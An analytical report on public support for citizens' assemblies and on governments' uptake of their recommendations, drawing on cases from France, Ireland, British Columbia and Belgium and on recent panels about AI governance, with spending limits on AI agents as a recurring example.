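People in all three countries modestly preferred advisory panels to binding ones. If the effects of a panel's power, size and level of agreement add up, respondents would pick a binding panel of 500 with a clear majority nearly 8 points more often than an advisory panel of 20 that split almost evenly. This assumes that size and agreement increase support for binding panels as much as for advisory ones, which may not be true.

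The preference for 500 members is a problem for anyone who wants a panel to write rules, because the assemblies that do so are much smaller. Goldberg and colleagues offered respondents only the two extremes, so their results don't show whether 150 members would reassure people much more than 40. The preference for mixed groups also needs careful interpretation, because the "stakeholders" on a panel about AI agents would probably include the companies that sell the agents.

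The published results on referendums conflict, though any effect is small. The article reports no discernible difference between sending a recommendation to a referendum and sending it to officials, whereas the supplement reports a gain of 1.9 points, nearly four times its standard error.

After making their choices, respondents rated panels as a way to involve citizens in political decisions. The average was 4.85 on a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 7 (very appropriate). Support was lower in another survey that asked a blunter question. In *Public support for deliberative citizens’ assemblies selected through sortition*, Pilet, Bol and colleagues (2023) asked 15,406 people in 15 Western European countries in spring 2020 whether it was a good idea to let randomly selected citizens make decisions "instead of politicians". The average was 4.32 on a scale from 0 (very bad) to 10 (very good),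 with 18 per cent answering 0 and 6 per cent answering 10. Pilet and colleagues chose this radical wording because they feared that people who disliked panels would still accept an advisory one as harmless.

Wording matters a lot, since the survey that DemocracyNext cites found majority support for requiring governments to carry out assemblies' recommendations. Requiring this of governments may sound much less drastic than replacing politicians, even if the panel would make the final decision in both cases.

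Support in the 15 countries was highest among people with little education, little confidence in their own understanding of politics and a low opinion of political elites. Pilet and colleagues point out that these are nearly the opposite of the people who usually agree to sit on panels. A panel on AI agents might therefore have the most support among people its organisers would struggle to recruit.

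Goldberg and colleagues also found that respondents who trusted ordinary citizens to make political decisions were more open to binding panels, as were those who said they had taken part in a panel, though neither group favoured binding power. The result for past participants is doubtful. Four per cent of the Irish respondents said they had taken part in a panel, which would be about 150,000 adults nationwide, but Ireland's national assemblies had seated only a few hundred. Most of these respondents were probably thinking of some other kind of meeting.

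### Liking the panel and liking its answer

In the conjoint experiment, whether the result matched the respondent's own view affected acceptance more than whether the panel's power was advisory or binding. Someone who wants AI agents to pay bills without asking may support the idea of a panel but turn against it if it recommends a limit.

Pilet and colleagues tested this in another way. They told half their respondents what share of the country agreed with one statement each on EU membership, social benefits and immigration. A lottery will probably produce a panel that thinks like the majority, so people who learn that most of the country agrees with them should expect a panel to side with them, and should therefore support panels more. They did on EU membership and immigration, but only slightly. On immigration, support was 0.35 points out of 10 higher among people with the most popular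 view than among those with the least popular.

On social benefits the difference was 1.38 points, but the same pattern was stronger among people who hadn't seen the figures. Pilet and colleagues think these respondents already knew where the country stood. Another possible explanation is that people who believe benefits make society more equal may also like panels for unrelated reasons. The conjoint result is better evidence because in that experiment the computer decided at random whether the panel agreed with the respondent.

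### How losers react

Political scientists call the losing side's willingness to accept a decision "losers' consent". In *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) tested it on 1,309 respondents in Ireland. Respondents first said whether the country should introduce a basic income of 200 euros a week for every adult, then read a story in which it had decided the opposite of what they wanted. A third of the stories had no panel. In another third, a panel had recommended what the respondent wanted, but the final decision went against the recommendation. In the rest, the panel had recommended against the respondent's view, and the final decision followed the recommendation. Either parliament or a referendum made the final decision.

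Respondents rated the fairness of the process and their willingness to accept the result from 0 to 10. The coefficients that Germann and colleagues report imply these averages:

| | Parliament decides: fairness / acceptance | Referendum decides: fairness / acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| No panel | 4.7 / 5.5 | 6.3 / 6.8 |
| Panel overruled | 5.0 / 5.6 | 6.9 / 7.0 |
| Panel followed | 5.9 / 6.3 | 6.9 / 7.1 |

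When parliament followed a panel, losers rated the process 1.2 points fairer than when there was no panel, and were 0.8 points more willing to accept the result. A referendum without a panel had larger effects. Losers were no angrier when a panel was overruled than when there was no panel, but the story included only one overruling, and people might react differently to a regulator that repeatedly ignored panels.

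Germann and colleagues conclude that it makes no difference whether politicians or voters overrule the panel, but their figures leave some doubt. Following the panel instead of overruling it raised fairness ratings by 0.9 points when parliament decided and by less than 0.1 when voters did, so people may care about a panel's advice mainly when politicians have the final say.

Because every respondent lost, any panel that got its way had disagreed with the respondent. The experiment therefore can't show whether losers gave higher ratings because they like politicians who listen to citizens, or because they thought an answer was probably reasonable if ordinary people had studied the question and agreed with parliament. On either explanation, someone who wanted agents to pay freely should accept a 100-euro limit more readily if a panel had recommended it.

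The benefit came entirely from people who rated their trust in politicians at 5 or lower out of 10. Those with more trust gave about the same ratings with or without a panel. Germann and colleagues cite a similar experiment on transport policy in Belgium, in which the panel's benefit shrank more when the authorities rejected both of its recommendations than when they rejected one. In *Mini publics lack of representativeness and legitimacy beliefs*, a later experiment with 1,308 respondents, Germann again found that a panel could make a process seem substantially more legitimate, but warns that even minor biases in its composition matter. That is worrying because so few invited people volunteer.

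*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, April 2026) is also about losers' consent, but it tested AI as a tool for explaining decisions and involved no citizen panel or rules for AI. The participants were 181 American workers recruited online, and the proposals were a $30 minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and a preference for domestic job applicants. Some participants gave a 45-minute interview to an AI interviewer. Some explored a display of other people's predicted positions, with recordings of those people describing their experiences. All participants then saw simulated decisions that went against them.

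The display raised trust in the process by 0.71 standard deviations, a large effect, and willingness to abide by the decisions by 0.34, a less certain result. The interview made people feel more heard but otherwise did little for the decision's legitimacy. Among people who had been interviewed, the display raised trust by only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and so took losing harder. If so, inviting the whole public to send comments to a panel could backfire with people whose comments don't prevail.

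The comparison group saw little more than the result, so almost any explanation might have helped. More troubling, the researchers chose the people in the display so that the crowd appeared to lean against each participant's view. The display that raised participants' trust was therefore skewed. A company could raise trust in the same way by selecting a few video clips of panel members.

### Whether anybody notices

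Respondents in these experiments are told about the panel, but most people outside an experiment won't hear about it. In the three-country survey, 46 per cent said they were not familiar with citizens' forums. Even in Ireland, which has held several prominent ones, 39 per cent said the same. Germann and colleagues screened out inattentive respondents, yet 22 per cent of those who remained couldn't say at the end of the questionnaire whether the story had included a panel. Of those whose story did include one, 34 per cent couldn't recall what the panel had recommended.

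The size of the benefit depends on how many people know about the panel. Suppose a panel's backing raises losers' acceptance of a spending limit by 0.8 points out of 10 among those who know about it, and one loser in five knows. Average acceptance among losers then rises by only 0.16 points. Publicity could increase that gain, though it would also reach people who dislike panels. Már and Gastil's *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?* found that respondents in three American states were on average unsure about panels or inclined to distrust them.

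Reviews of the wider research disagree about how much panels affect people who weren't on them. *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy* (van der Does and Jacquet, 2021) examined 60 studies published between 1999 and 2018, covering lasting effects on participants and effects on everyone else. It reports a few consistent results but describes the evidence for most effects as tentative or mixed. A newer summary, People Powered's *Impacts of Citizens’ Assemblies*, reports consistent evidence that just learning about an assembly increases trust in government and in other citizens. It draws on nearly 70 studies, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Impacts of citizens' assemblies*. People Powered promotes citizen participation, and "consistent" seems too strong because the Irish experiment found no benefit among people who already trusted politicians.

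Acceptance may also depend on what people learn about the panel's members. The Loop's *How minipublics can help democracy*, an article on a political science blog, describes a study of a panel on whether Northern Ireland should stay in the United Kingdom. People there cared most about whether the panel included members who shared the trait most relevant to the question, such as being unionist. For a panel on bill-paying agents, publicising that some members regularly run out of money before payday might reassure people in that position more than publishing a table of members' ages and regions.

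### From basic income to AI agents

None of these experiments covered rules for AI, so any conclusion about agents is an inference from climate policy, immigration and basic income. Some of the results should carry over fairly well. In the three-country experiment, results were very similar even though the countries had quite different levels of political trust. In the Irish one, panels had about the same effect on people with weak opinions about basic income as on people with strong ones, which is encouraging because many people have hardly formed a view on limits for AI agents. Respondents also preferred panels on climate change to panels on immigration, perhaps because immigration divides people more. Limits on AI agents don't yet divide the public in that way.

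The results may not apply outside rich democracies. The political scientist Paulis notes that research on public support for panels has largely been confined to Western democracies.

A bigger gap is that the final decision in these experiments belonged to politicians, voters or the panel itself, never to a company. People who distrust a technology company might value a panel's involvement even more than people who distrust parliament do. Or they might dismiss the panel as advertising if the company had paid for it. Researchers could test this at low cost by adapting the Irish design. They would ask people whether agents should need permission to spend more than 100 euros, then tell each person that the decision had gone against their view. They would vary whether a company or a regulator made the decision, whether a panel had agreed with it, and who had paid for the panel.

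## What governments did with panels' recommendations

In the Irish experiment on basic income, people on the losing side thought a decision was fairer when parliament had followed a panel's advice. In practice, governments usually follow only some of a panel's advice, and estimates of how much they follow depend heavily on who makes them.

### Counting what a government adopted

The usual measure of uptake is the share of a panel's recommendations that the authority carried out. A panel on AI agents might recommend nine modest measures, such as a leaflet and a helpline, and one rule that agents must ask before paying more than 100 euros. If the government carried out everything except the rule, uptake would be 90 per cent, even though agents could still make those payments without asking.

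Analysts also have to make judgement calls when they calculate the percentage of recommendations adopted. If the government sets the threshold at 1,000 euros, one analyst will say the rule was adopted and another will say it was too weakened to count. If the ministry was going to open the helpline anyway, counting it as a success gives the panel credit for something it didn't cause. The percentage also depends on when analysts count, because ministers abandon some promises and take years to fulfil others.

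The most quoted figures come from the OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions: Catching the Deliberative Wave* (2020), which covers 289 panels held between 1986 and October 2019 but has implementation data for only 55. Authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations in 42 of those 55 cases (76 per cent), all of them in 20 (36 per cent) and none in six (11 per cent).

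Those figures leave out 234 cases whose outcomes are unknown. Among the known cases, 76 per cent of authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations, but the share across all cases could be anywhere from 15 to 96 per cent. Authorities that ignored a panel probably kept worse records of what became of its advice. The study also included a panel only if decision-makers had agreed to respond to its recommendations and act on them. About half of the panels were local, and the most common subject was urban planning. The OECD lists a better understanding of impact among the tasks for future research.

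Font, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Cherry-picking participation*, traced what happened to individual proposals from 39 public participation exercises that Spanish municipalities ran between 2007 and 2011. They sampled up to 20 proposals from each exercise, and in 2014 they searched records and interviewed officials, politicians and participants. A council's promise didn't count unless the council had acted on it. Of the 571 proposals whose outcomes the researchers could establish, councils had fully implemented 35 per cent. Councils had dropped about half of the rest and had altered or only partly carried out the other half. For example, one activity proposed for weekdays took place only at weekends.

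Councils' choices were fairly predictable. Proposals that both the governing politicians and the responsible civil servants fully supported had a 46 per cent chance of being fully implemented, compared with 17 per cent for other proposals. The chance was 26 per cent for proposals that broke with existing practice and 42 per cent for those that didn't. Councils were about 20 percentage points more likely to reject expensive proposals than cheap ones. Font and colleagues call this cherry-picking, and they suspect that councils would have carried out many of the successful proposals even if no resident had asked for them.

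Officials were interviewed after the event and may have wrongly remembered supporting proposals that their council went on to carry out. That could exaggerate the effect of support, but it is less likely to explain the effect of cost. A bigger limitation is that the 39 exercises weren't a sample of citizen panels. They included advisory councils, planning workshops and participatory budgets, in which residents decide how to spend part of the municipal budget. Proposals from participatory budgets had a 51 per cent chance of full implementation, against 30 per cent for the rest, probably because the council had already committed the money.

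Recent reviews of climate panels are less encouraging than the OECD's figures. CAST's *Using citizens’ assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), a briefing from a British research centre, says national climate assemblies appear to have had limited influence on policy and suggests that their recommendations are hard to fit into policymaking. Climate.Table's *Climate Citizens’ Councils* (2025) reports on a study of 57 German panels that found only a marginal direct impact. The study was commissioned by a climate movement that has started its own citizens' council, so the movement had an interest in showing that the official ones achieve little. Still, the contrast with the OECD's figures isn't surprising, because a national climate policy provokes opposition from several industries, while a town can redesign a square without persuading anyone outside the town hall.

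### France and the promise of "no filter"

President Emmanuel Macron announced the Citizens' Convention on Climate in April 2019, after the "yellow vest" protests against a fuel tax. Its 150 members, chosen by lot, had to find socially fair ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions to at least 40 per cent below their 1990 level by 2030. Macron promised that the most fully developed proposals would go "sans filtre" (without filter) to a referendum, to parliament or directly into regulation (Terra Nova, *Convention citoyenne pour le climat*, 2020).

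The written mandate promised much less. Charles Girard points out in Verfassungsblog's *Lessons from the French Citizens' Climate Convention* (2021) that the prime minister's letter committed the government only "to give a public response". Under the French constitution, only parliament can pass laws, so Macron could also promise to send it a text but not that it would pass the text. Many members understandably thought he had promised to adopt their proposals.

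France's citizen climate assembly delivered 149 proposals in June 2020. President Macron immediately rejected three: a 4 per cent tax on dividends, a motorway speed limit of 110 kilometres an hour, and a new preamble to the constitution. Ministers, industry groups and members then negotiated over the rest. By December he was complaining that a text wasn't "the Bible or the Koran" just because 150 citizens had written it. The government's bill, published early in 2021, contained about 40 per cent of the proposals, according to DW's *France's citizen climate assembly* (2021).

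Many of the proposals that survived were weakened. The convention wanted shops of every size to sell half of their products without packaging by 2030. According to the consultancy Carbone 4, the bill required shops larger than 400 square metres to give a fifth of their floor space to such sales. The convention also wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but parliament cut the limit to two and a half. When the ban took effect in 2023, it covered three routes from Paris, all of which Air France had given up in 2020 as a condition of its state rescue. An analyst could honestly record the ban as a modified success, even though it stopped almost no flights.

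The government was generous in assessing its own progress. *Récapitulatif des 12 mesures de la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat*, a list by the campaign group Réseau Action Climat, names 12 measures that the government considered partly or fully done although they were missing from the 2021 budget bill. One was support for compostable packaging, for which the government cited 80 million euros to help municipalities meet obligations on food and garden waste that were already due to begin in 2023.

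Independent researchers disagree as well.

| Count | Adopted unchanged | Adopted in modified form | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courant, June 2021 | 10% | 37% | 53% |
| Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025 | 20% | 51% | 29% |

Courant (2021), in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens’ Convention for Climate*, counted what was in the climate bill and in direct government orders before parliament had finished with the bill. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate*, could examine four more years of policy. The tax on heavy cars shows how much later policy can change the assessment. The convention wanted the tax to start at 1,400 kilograms, and an organiser told DW in February 2021 that the government had quashed it after complaints from French manufacturers. It wasn't in the climate bill, but the budget already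 contained a weaker version, which took effect in 2022 for cars above 1,800 kilograms. Later budgets lowered the threshold.

How modified proposals are counted makes an even larger difference. On the 2025 figures, uptake is 71 per cent if a modified proposal counts as adopted, about 46 per cent if it counts as half and 20 per cent if it counts as rejected. The members had wanted "ecocide", meaning severe damage to the environment, to be a crime, but the government made it a lesser offence. They gave this compromise less than half marks, 2.7 out of 10, according to Natura Sciences.

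Averchenkova and colleagues also found that the government preferred recommendations that offered people incentives to those that imposed rules, and responded better to detailed recommendations than to vague ones. Some of the convention's ideas had not been part of the political debate before it met. That is better evidence of influence than any percentage, because the government can't have been planning measures that nobody was discussing.

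The convention's design made cherry-picking easy. Girard argues that its broad mandate invited a long list of unrelated measures from which a government could choose. Members worked in five groups of 30, and Courant, who observed the sessions, says most members voted on measures they hadn't examined. They could have asked for a referendum on the whole package, but they voted against holding one on most of it because they feared the public would reject it. Courant cites studies suggesting that the public would have approved nearly all of it, though survey leads can disappear once a campaign begins.

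Macron promised a referendum on adding the climate and biodiversity to Article 1 of the constitution. Both houses of parliament had to agree on the wording first, and the Senate objected to the word "guarantee". The government gave up in July 2021. That May, on behalf of a citizen, Forteza (2021) had submitted a written question to the environment minister, *Reprise « sans filtre » des propositions de la CCC*, about the broken promise to take up the panel's proposals "without filter". She renewed the question in January 2022, and it lapsed that June when the parliamentary term ended.

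After a law passes, the government may still have to issue rules to implement it. The Climate and Resilience Act of August 2021 needed well over a hundred. The Cour des comptes, France's public audit court, reported in *Évaluation annuelle de la mise en œuvre des mesures prévues* (2024) that the government had issued 53 per cent of the required decrees by June 2022 and 74 per cent by that December. Rules on environmental labels for products were among those still waiting for consultation or further analysis in 2023.

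### Ireland, where voters decide

Ireland can change its constitution only by referendum, so neither a panel nor parliament can change it alone. In the Convention on the Constitution of 2012 to 2014, 66 citizens chosen by lottery sat with 33 politicians and an independent chair. The government promised to respond to each report in parliament within four months. In April 2013, 79 per cent of the members voted for same-sex marriage, and in May 2015, 62 per cent of voters approved it in a referendum. On the same day, 73 per cent of voters rejected the convention's proposal to lower the minimum age for presidents.

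The next body, the Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018, consisted of 99 citizens and a judge. On abortion, 64 per cent of members favoured allowing it without restriction as to reason, which went further than most politicians had been willing to go. A parliamentary committee spent several months on the assembly's report and made similar recommendations, and in May 2018 voters removed the constitutional ban by 66 to 34 per cent. The 64 and 66 per cent figures are close partly by chance, since members and voters were answering different questions. The assembly's less famous work received less attention from the government, which had to respond in parliament to all five of the assembly's reports but had responded to only three a year after the assembly finished.

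A later assembly, on gender equality, recommended in 2021 that Ireland replace the constitution's passage on women's duties in the home and extend protection to families not based on marriage. It wanted to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support carers, but under the government's amendment the state would "strive to support" care within families. On 8 March 2024, 74 per cent of voters rejected the care amendment and 68 per cent rejected the family amendment, although both had been ahead in polls a few weeks earlier.

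The defeats are weak evidence that Irish panels have lost touch with the public, though they are often cited as proof of it. Voters never saw the assembly's own wording on care, and some carers and disabled people opposed the amendment because it promised too little. Nobody knows how the assembly's version would have done. The vote does show that a panel's involvement doesn't guarantee that a referendum will pass.

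### A majority that wasn't enough

In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia set up a citizens' assembly solely to decide whether to change the province's voting system and, if so, to what. The government promised beforehand to hold a referendum on any new system the assembly chose. After nearly a year, the members voted 146 to 7 for a form of proportional representation in which voters rank the candidates.

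In May 2005, 57.7 per cent of voters in British Columbia supported the voting system proposed by the province's citizens' assembly, with majorities in 77 of 79 electoral districts. The rules required 60 per cent across the province, so the old system stayed. By the usual measure, uptake was zero, even though the government had kept its promise to put the proposal to a referendum. When the province voted again in 2009, only 39 per cent were in favour.

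The higher threshold is defensible, since a party that wins a bare majority shouldn't be able to rewrite the electoral rules. But the politicians who set it had won their seats under the system it protected. A panel's sponsor can promise to put the panel's recommendation to a vote and still strongly influence the result through the rules of that vote.

### Panels that don't disband

After a temporary panel disbands, its members have little power to make officials respond as they are supposed to. Some governments have created standing bodies partly for that reason. In 2019 the parliament of Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, with about 80,000 inhabitants, passed a decree creating a permanent citizens' council of 24 members chosen by lottery. The council picks the questions and calls a separate assembly of 25 to 50 people to deliberate on each.

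The assembly presents its recommendations in public to the relevant parliamentary committee and the responsible minister, who must say which ones they will carry out and give reasons for refusing any others. About a year later, they meet the citizens in public again to report on progress, which the permanent council tracks in between. Parliament does not have to agree to the recommendations, but the process makes it hard to drop one quietly, as happened to many elsewhere. It also takes the choice of question away from the government. Ostbelgien is tiny, though, and a minister who must face the same few dozen people a year later may feel more pressure there than in a country of 60 million.

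Paris set up a standing assembly of 100 residents in 2021. Its members draft citizens' bills with help from city officials, and the Council of Paris votes on them. In July 2024 the council passed the first, a package of about 20 measures on homelessness. A vote is a clearer reply than a letter explaining the council's reasons, because each councillor has to be for or against. However, the assembly exists by a council resolution, so a later majority could abolish it.

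### What goes with uptake

| Panel | Question | Commitment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2004 | Which voting system? | Referendum on any new system | 57.7% in favour, below the 60% required |
| Ireland, 2013 | Same-sex marriage | Reply in parliament within four months | Passed by referendum |
| Ireland, 2017 | Abortion | Reply in parliament | Passed by referendum |
| France, 2019–20 | How to cut emissions by 40% | "No filter" in speeches, a public response in writing | Most proposals weakened or dropped |
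| Ireland, 2020–21 | Gender equality | Reply in parliament | Two amendments, reworded by the government, failed |
| Ostbelgien, since 2019 | Chosen by citizens | Reasoned reply and a progress report | Depends on the topic |
| Paris, 2024 | Homelessness | Vote by the city council | Bill passed |

A promise made in advance is useful when the sponsor can keep it. British Columbia's government had the power to hold a referendum and held one. Macron promised more than a president can deliver, and his government could have met its written commitment by issuing a press release.

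Narrow questions seem to help because the sponsor can't adopt only the easy parts of the answer. They also make the outcome all or nothing. Most of the 149 proposals from France's convention were at least partly adopted, while British Columbia's assembly made a single proposal, which was not adopted.

Governments that have a duty to reply to a panel do reply, sometimes late, but there is little evidence that the duty changes what they do. Referendums take the decision away from ministers who might weaken the proposal, but Irish voters have approved only three of the six amendments that grew out of panels' work. The third, in 2018, removed blasphemy from the constitution. Help with drafting probably makes a proposal harder to misread. The French government's preference for detailed recommendations is consistent with this, though the convention may have been able to write more detail on easier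 problems.

Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of these features. A more serious problem is that governments choose which questions go to panels. Ireland's Labour Party already wanted a referendum on same-sex marriage when it entered government in 2011, but its larger coalition partner was hesitant, and the convention gave them a way to proceed. Polls showed majority support before the convention voted. The convention may have brought the change about some years sooner, or made it politically safer for nervous politicians to support, but it doesn't account for the whole result.

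High uptake can therefore be a sign that a panel had very little effect. A government that consults panels only where it already leans towards change might adopt eight recommendations out of ten, seven of which it would have adopted anyway. A government that refers its hardest disputes might adopt only two out of ten, neither of which it would have adopted otherwise. The second government's panels changed twice as many decisions with a quarter of the uptake. A legislature could learn more by listing ten questions it is willing to refer, drawing lots to send five of them to panels, and comparing what it does about each group. Even that would take many years to give a clear answer, since ten questions are very few.

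### When the rule binds an industry

None of these panels dealt with AI. The French proposals that would have bound airlines, car makers and shops are the closest parallels to a limit on AI agents, and they fared badly. The government preferred incentives to rules, and requiring agents to ask before paying would be a rule. Companies would lobby against it, as French car makers apparently did against the weight tax, and the easiest concession would be to raise the payment threshold until the requirement hardly ever applied.

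Delay is another problem. Fourteen months passed between the French convention's report and the law, and 16 months after that a quarter of the necessary decrees were still missing. In Ireland, about 20 months separated the assembly's vote on abortion from the new legislation. The questions of marriage and abortion did not change during that wait, but a spending limit written for this year's shopping agents might, after 30 months, apply to products that no longer make separate payments.

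These delays come mostly from legislation, and a regulator that already has the power to set thresholds could act much sooner. The Spanish results also give some reason for hope, because councils favoured proposals that cost them little, and a 100-euro threshold would cost a regulator almost nothing. But it would cost the companies a good deal more, and the Spanish study measured only the cost to councils, so it doesn't show how a regulator would behave once the companies objected.

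## Panels on AI convened by public bodies, universities and charities

Regulators, researchers and campaigners have been putting questions about AI to citizen panels since at least 2019. Most of the questions were about software that helps doctors, employers or officials make decisions, or about how governments should use AI. Hardly any were about agents acting alone. The answers are still relevant to agents because they show which decisions informed lay people want humans to keep making, and whether they can turn that preference into a rule that others could apply. AI companies have paid for larger forums of their own, but public bodies, universities and non-profits convened the seven panels below.

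| Panel | Convener | Members | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK juries on explainable AI, 2019 | Data protection regulator and a health research centre | 36, in two juries | Is it more important for AI to be accurate or to explain itself? |
| People's Panel on AI, UK, 2023 | Connected by Data, a campaign group | 11 | What should happen next with AI? |
| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | Belgian government | 60 | How should the EU handle AI? |
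| Taiwanese deliberative poll, 2024 | Digital ministry, with Stanford | About 450 | How could AI make online information more trustworthy? |
| National Deliberation on AI Policies, US, 2025 | Stanford | 202 nationally, 52 from Colorado | What should the law require of software that makes decisions about people? |
| Snohomish County assembly, US, 2026 | County council and Civic Genius, a non-profit programme | 29 who finished | How should the county use AI? |
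| Brussels jury, published 2026 | University researchers | About 20 | How should software agents share out electricity in a shortage? |

### Accuracy or an explanation

The two British juries, in Coventry and Manchester, each met for five days. Members compared three imaginary AI systems. The most accurate gave no explanation of its decisions, the least accurate explained them fully, and the third was in between on both. Members chose among the three in four settings: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and picking offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution.

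Van der Veer and colleagues reported the results in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021). In the two medical settings, jurors preferred accuracy. In the other two, they thought an explanation mattered at least as much as accuracy. They reasoned that a wrong diagnosis can do a patient great harm, whereas a rejected job applicant can use an explanation to do better next time. They also thought explanations help people spot bias. The regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, published guidance in 2020 that drew on the juries' view that the need for an explanation depends on the setting.

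The result is a reason to avoid a single rule for all agents. People might accept an agent that reorders printer paper without asking but object to one that reorders morphine. However, the juries had to accept the trade-off as the organisers described it, and members couldn't ask for a system that was both accurate and easy to explain. That same year, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that engineers often don't have to choose between the two. A panel on agents could face a similar false choice if its briefing presented constant interruptions as the only alternative to full autonomy.

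### Panels with broad questions

The People's Panel on AI met in London in the week of the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023. Its 11 members attended the AI Fringe, a programme of public events held alongside the summit, then called for citizens to have a central role in governing AI, including through a continuing panel, and for support for people whose work AI would change. Connected by Data had the process independently evaluated, but even a well-run panel of 11 is so small that a view held by a tenth of the public would be missing from it nearly a third of the time. The government hadn't convened the panel and had no obligation to respond to it.

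Belgium's panel was larger and had an official convener. Over three weekends in early 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the EU, 60 randomly selected residents discussed AI and agreed on nine broad messages. The panel met too late to influence the most important European decision on AI, because negotiators had settled the main terms of the EU's AI Act in December 2023.

Taiwan held an online deliberative poll in March 2024. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* lists it among the lab's projects on AI. That July, the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that required large platforms to verify who was paying for advertisements. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time of the poll, has presented the law as a result of the public's deliberation. The poll may well have helped, but Taiwan had already introduced a similar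 rule for investment advertisements in 2023, so the government was probably moving towards such a law anyway.

### A poll on Colorado's AI law

Panel members can say more about a draft rule than about AI in general. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 deliberative poll on proposals from a law that Colorado had passed the year before. The law covers software that makes predictions or decisions about people, such as whether to offer them a job or a home, but not generative AI. Under the 2024 text, a person turned down by such a system can appeal, and a human must review the appeal if technically feasible. Participants discussed AI in workplaces, health care and housing, consumer rights, and how to divide legal responsibility between the companies that develop a system and those that use it.

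The lab had separate control groups of 273 people from across the country and 67 from Colorado. That is better than most panels on AI, but the Colorado groups were small. A simple comparison of the share in favour of a proposal among the 52 Colorado participants and the 67 controls has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, against 9 for the national groups. Using each person's answers from before and after the event would narrow those margins. It would still be hard to tell whether informed Coloradans disagreed with informed Americans in general unless they differed by about 15 points or more.

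Meanwhile, the law was changing. The legislature had delayed its start from February to 30 June 2026, according to Government Technology. The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* reports that in March 2026 a working group that included the president of the state's Chamber of Commerce unanimously backed a new framework. Under the group's proposals, a business, school or government body would have to tell people when it used AI to make an important decision about them. Developers would have to give their customers instructions for "meaningful human review, where applicable", according to KUNC's *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026).

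The words "where applicable" don't specify when human review is required, a question that a panel could help to answer. Stanford's lab organised the poll on its own initiative, whereas the working group's members had the legislature's attention and could bargain over the text. Such a group can learn from a poll what informed people want, but only if at least one member is interested in finding out.

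### Rules for a county's own software

Snohomish County, in the Seattle area, has more than 870,000 people. In July 2025 its council voted 3 to 1 to have a citizens' assembly propose rules for the county's use of AI, according to The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026). The council was to consider the proposals, hold public hearings, and say which ones it would adopt and why. Much like the Irish assemblies, this one had an advisory role, and the council had a duty to reply.

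Civic Genius, which ran the assembly, posted 15,000 letters to randomly selected addresses, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. Staff also delivered about 250 by hand to social services and care providers, hoping to reach people without a permanent address. Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that 32 of the 40 residents selected attended the first day and 29 finished. However, New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, the announcement of an event in November 2026, says that all 40 deliberated. The difference matters because the organisers had balanced the original group by age, sex, race and district, and did not rebalance it when people dropped out. Members received childcare and $500 for about 40 hours, or about $12.50 an hour, which is below Washington State's minimum wage.

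The assembly met over three weekends in May and June 2026. The public radio station KNKX published the fullest account, *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). The station's earlier reporting on officials' use of ChatGPT had helped inspire the choice of topic, and the reporter also spoke to the assembly, so the account doesn't come from a complete outsider.

Members heard from academics, company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway. They also went through a list of the AI tools that the county already used, including number-plate cameras and a program that suggests questions to emergency call handlers. Several were annoyed that so many were already in use. On the second weekend they acted out scenes. In one, a caller tried to report a heart attack to an automated operator that didn't treat the call as urgent, which seems very likely to turn people against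 AI operators. The other scene that KNKX describes, a confrontation over data centres, didn't show AI in a good light either. A fairer exercise would have added a scene in which all the human operators were busy and software answered at once.

No county staff spoke. A spokeswoman said the county executive kept them away to protect the assembly's independence, although one of the councilmembers behind the project had suggested sending people from the IT department. Keeping staff away protected members from a sales pitch by the people they were meant to regulate, but it also meant they wrote rules for programs without being able to question anyone who ran them. Staff could have given evidence in public and left before the discussion.

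On the last day, members voted anonymously on each proposal, and 35 proposals reached the required 80 per cent. The final report also listed those with 50 to 80 per cent support. One of these, that the county should use AI as a tool for its employees and not to replace a whole department or type of job, got 79 per cent. If all 29 members voted, that is 23 votes, one short of the 24 needed. Three members had dropped out since the first day, and their votes could easily have changed the result, so the council shouldn't treat that proposal very differently from those that just passed.

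Some members also wanted to discuss the environmental effects of data centres, but the facilitators kept steering them back to the county's own use of AI. These members wrote their proposals in their own time, and the organisers eventually agreed to add them as an appendix. Keeping to the mandate was reasonable, since the council had asked about county services. But members who think the most important question is off the agenda may reasonably doubt how much influence they have over the decision.

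### Agents that share out electricity

The Brussels jury came closest to considering agents acting alone. In *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026) asked residents to imagine a brownout, a partial shortage of power, in which software agents decided which households got electricity and how much. An official could hardly approve thousands of these decisions one by one while the grid was failing, so the limits had to be set beforehand. Jurors ranked types of household and the values that should guide the agents, then set conditions for applying those values.

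People can limit an agent by setting its priorities in advance and letting it apply them unsupervised, instead of making it ask permission. A panel could do this for agents that pay household bills by deciding, for example, that rent and heating come before subscriptions when the money won't cover everything. Such a ranking would protect a family when nobody is awake to approve a payment, but it would be less useful in a case the panel hadn't imagined.

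The jury met for three eight-hour sessions and spent about a third of its time learning. Jurors wrote short utopian or dystopian stories about the system and illustrated them with an image generator, to make the future easier to picture. Many jurors dropped out, even though the organisers paid them and held the sessions at weekends.

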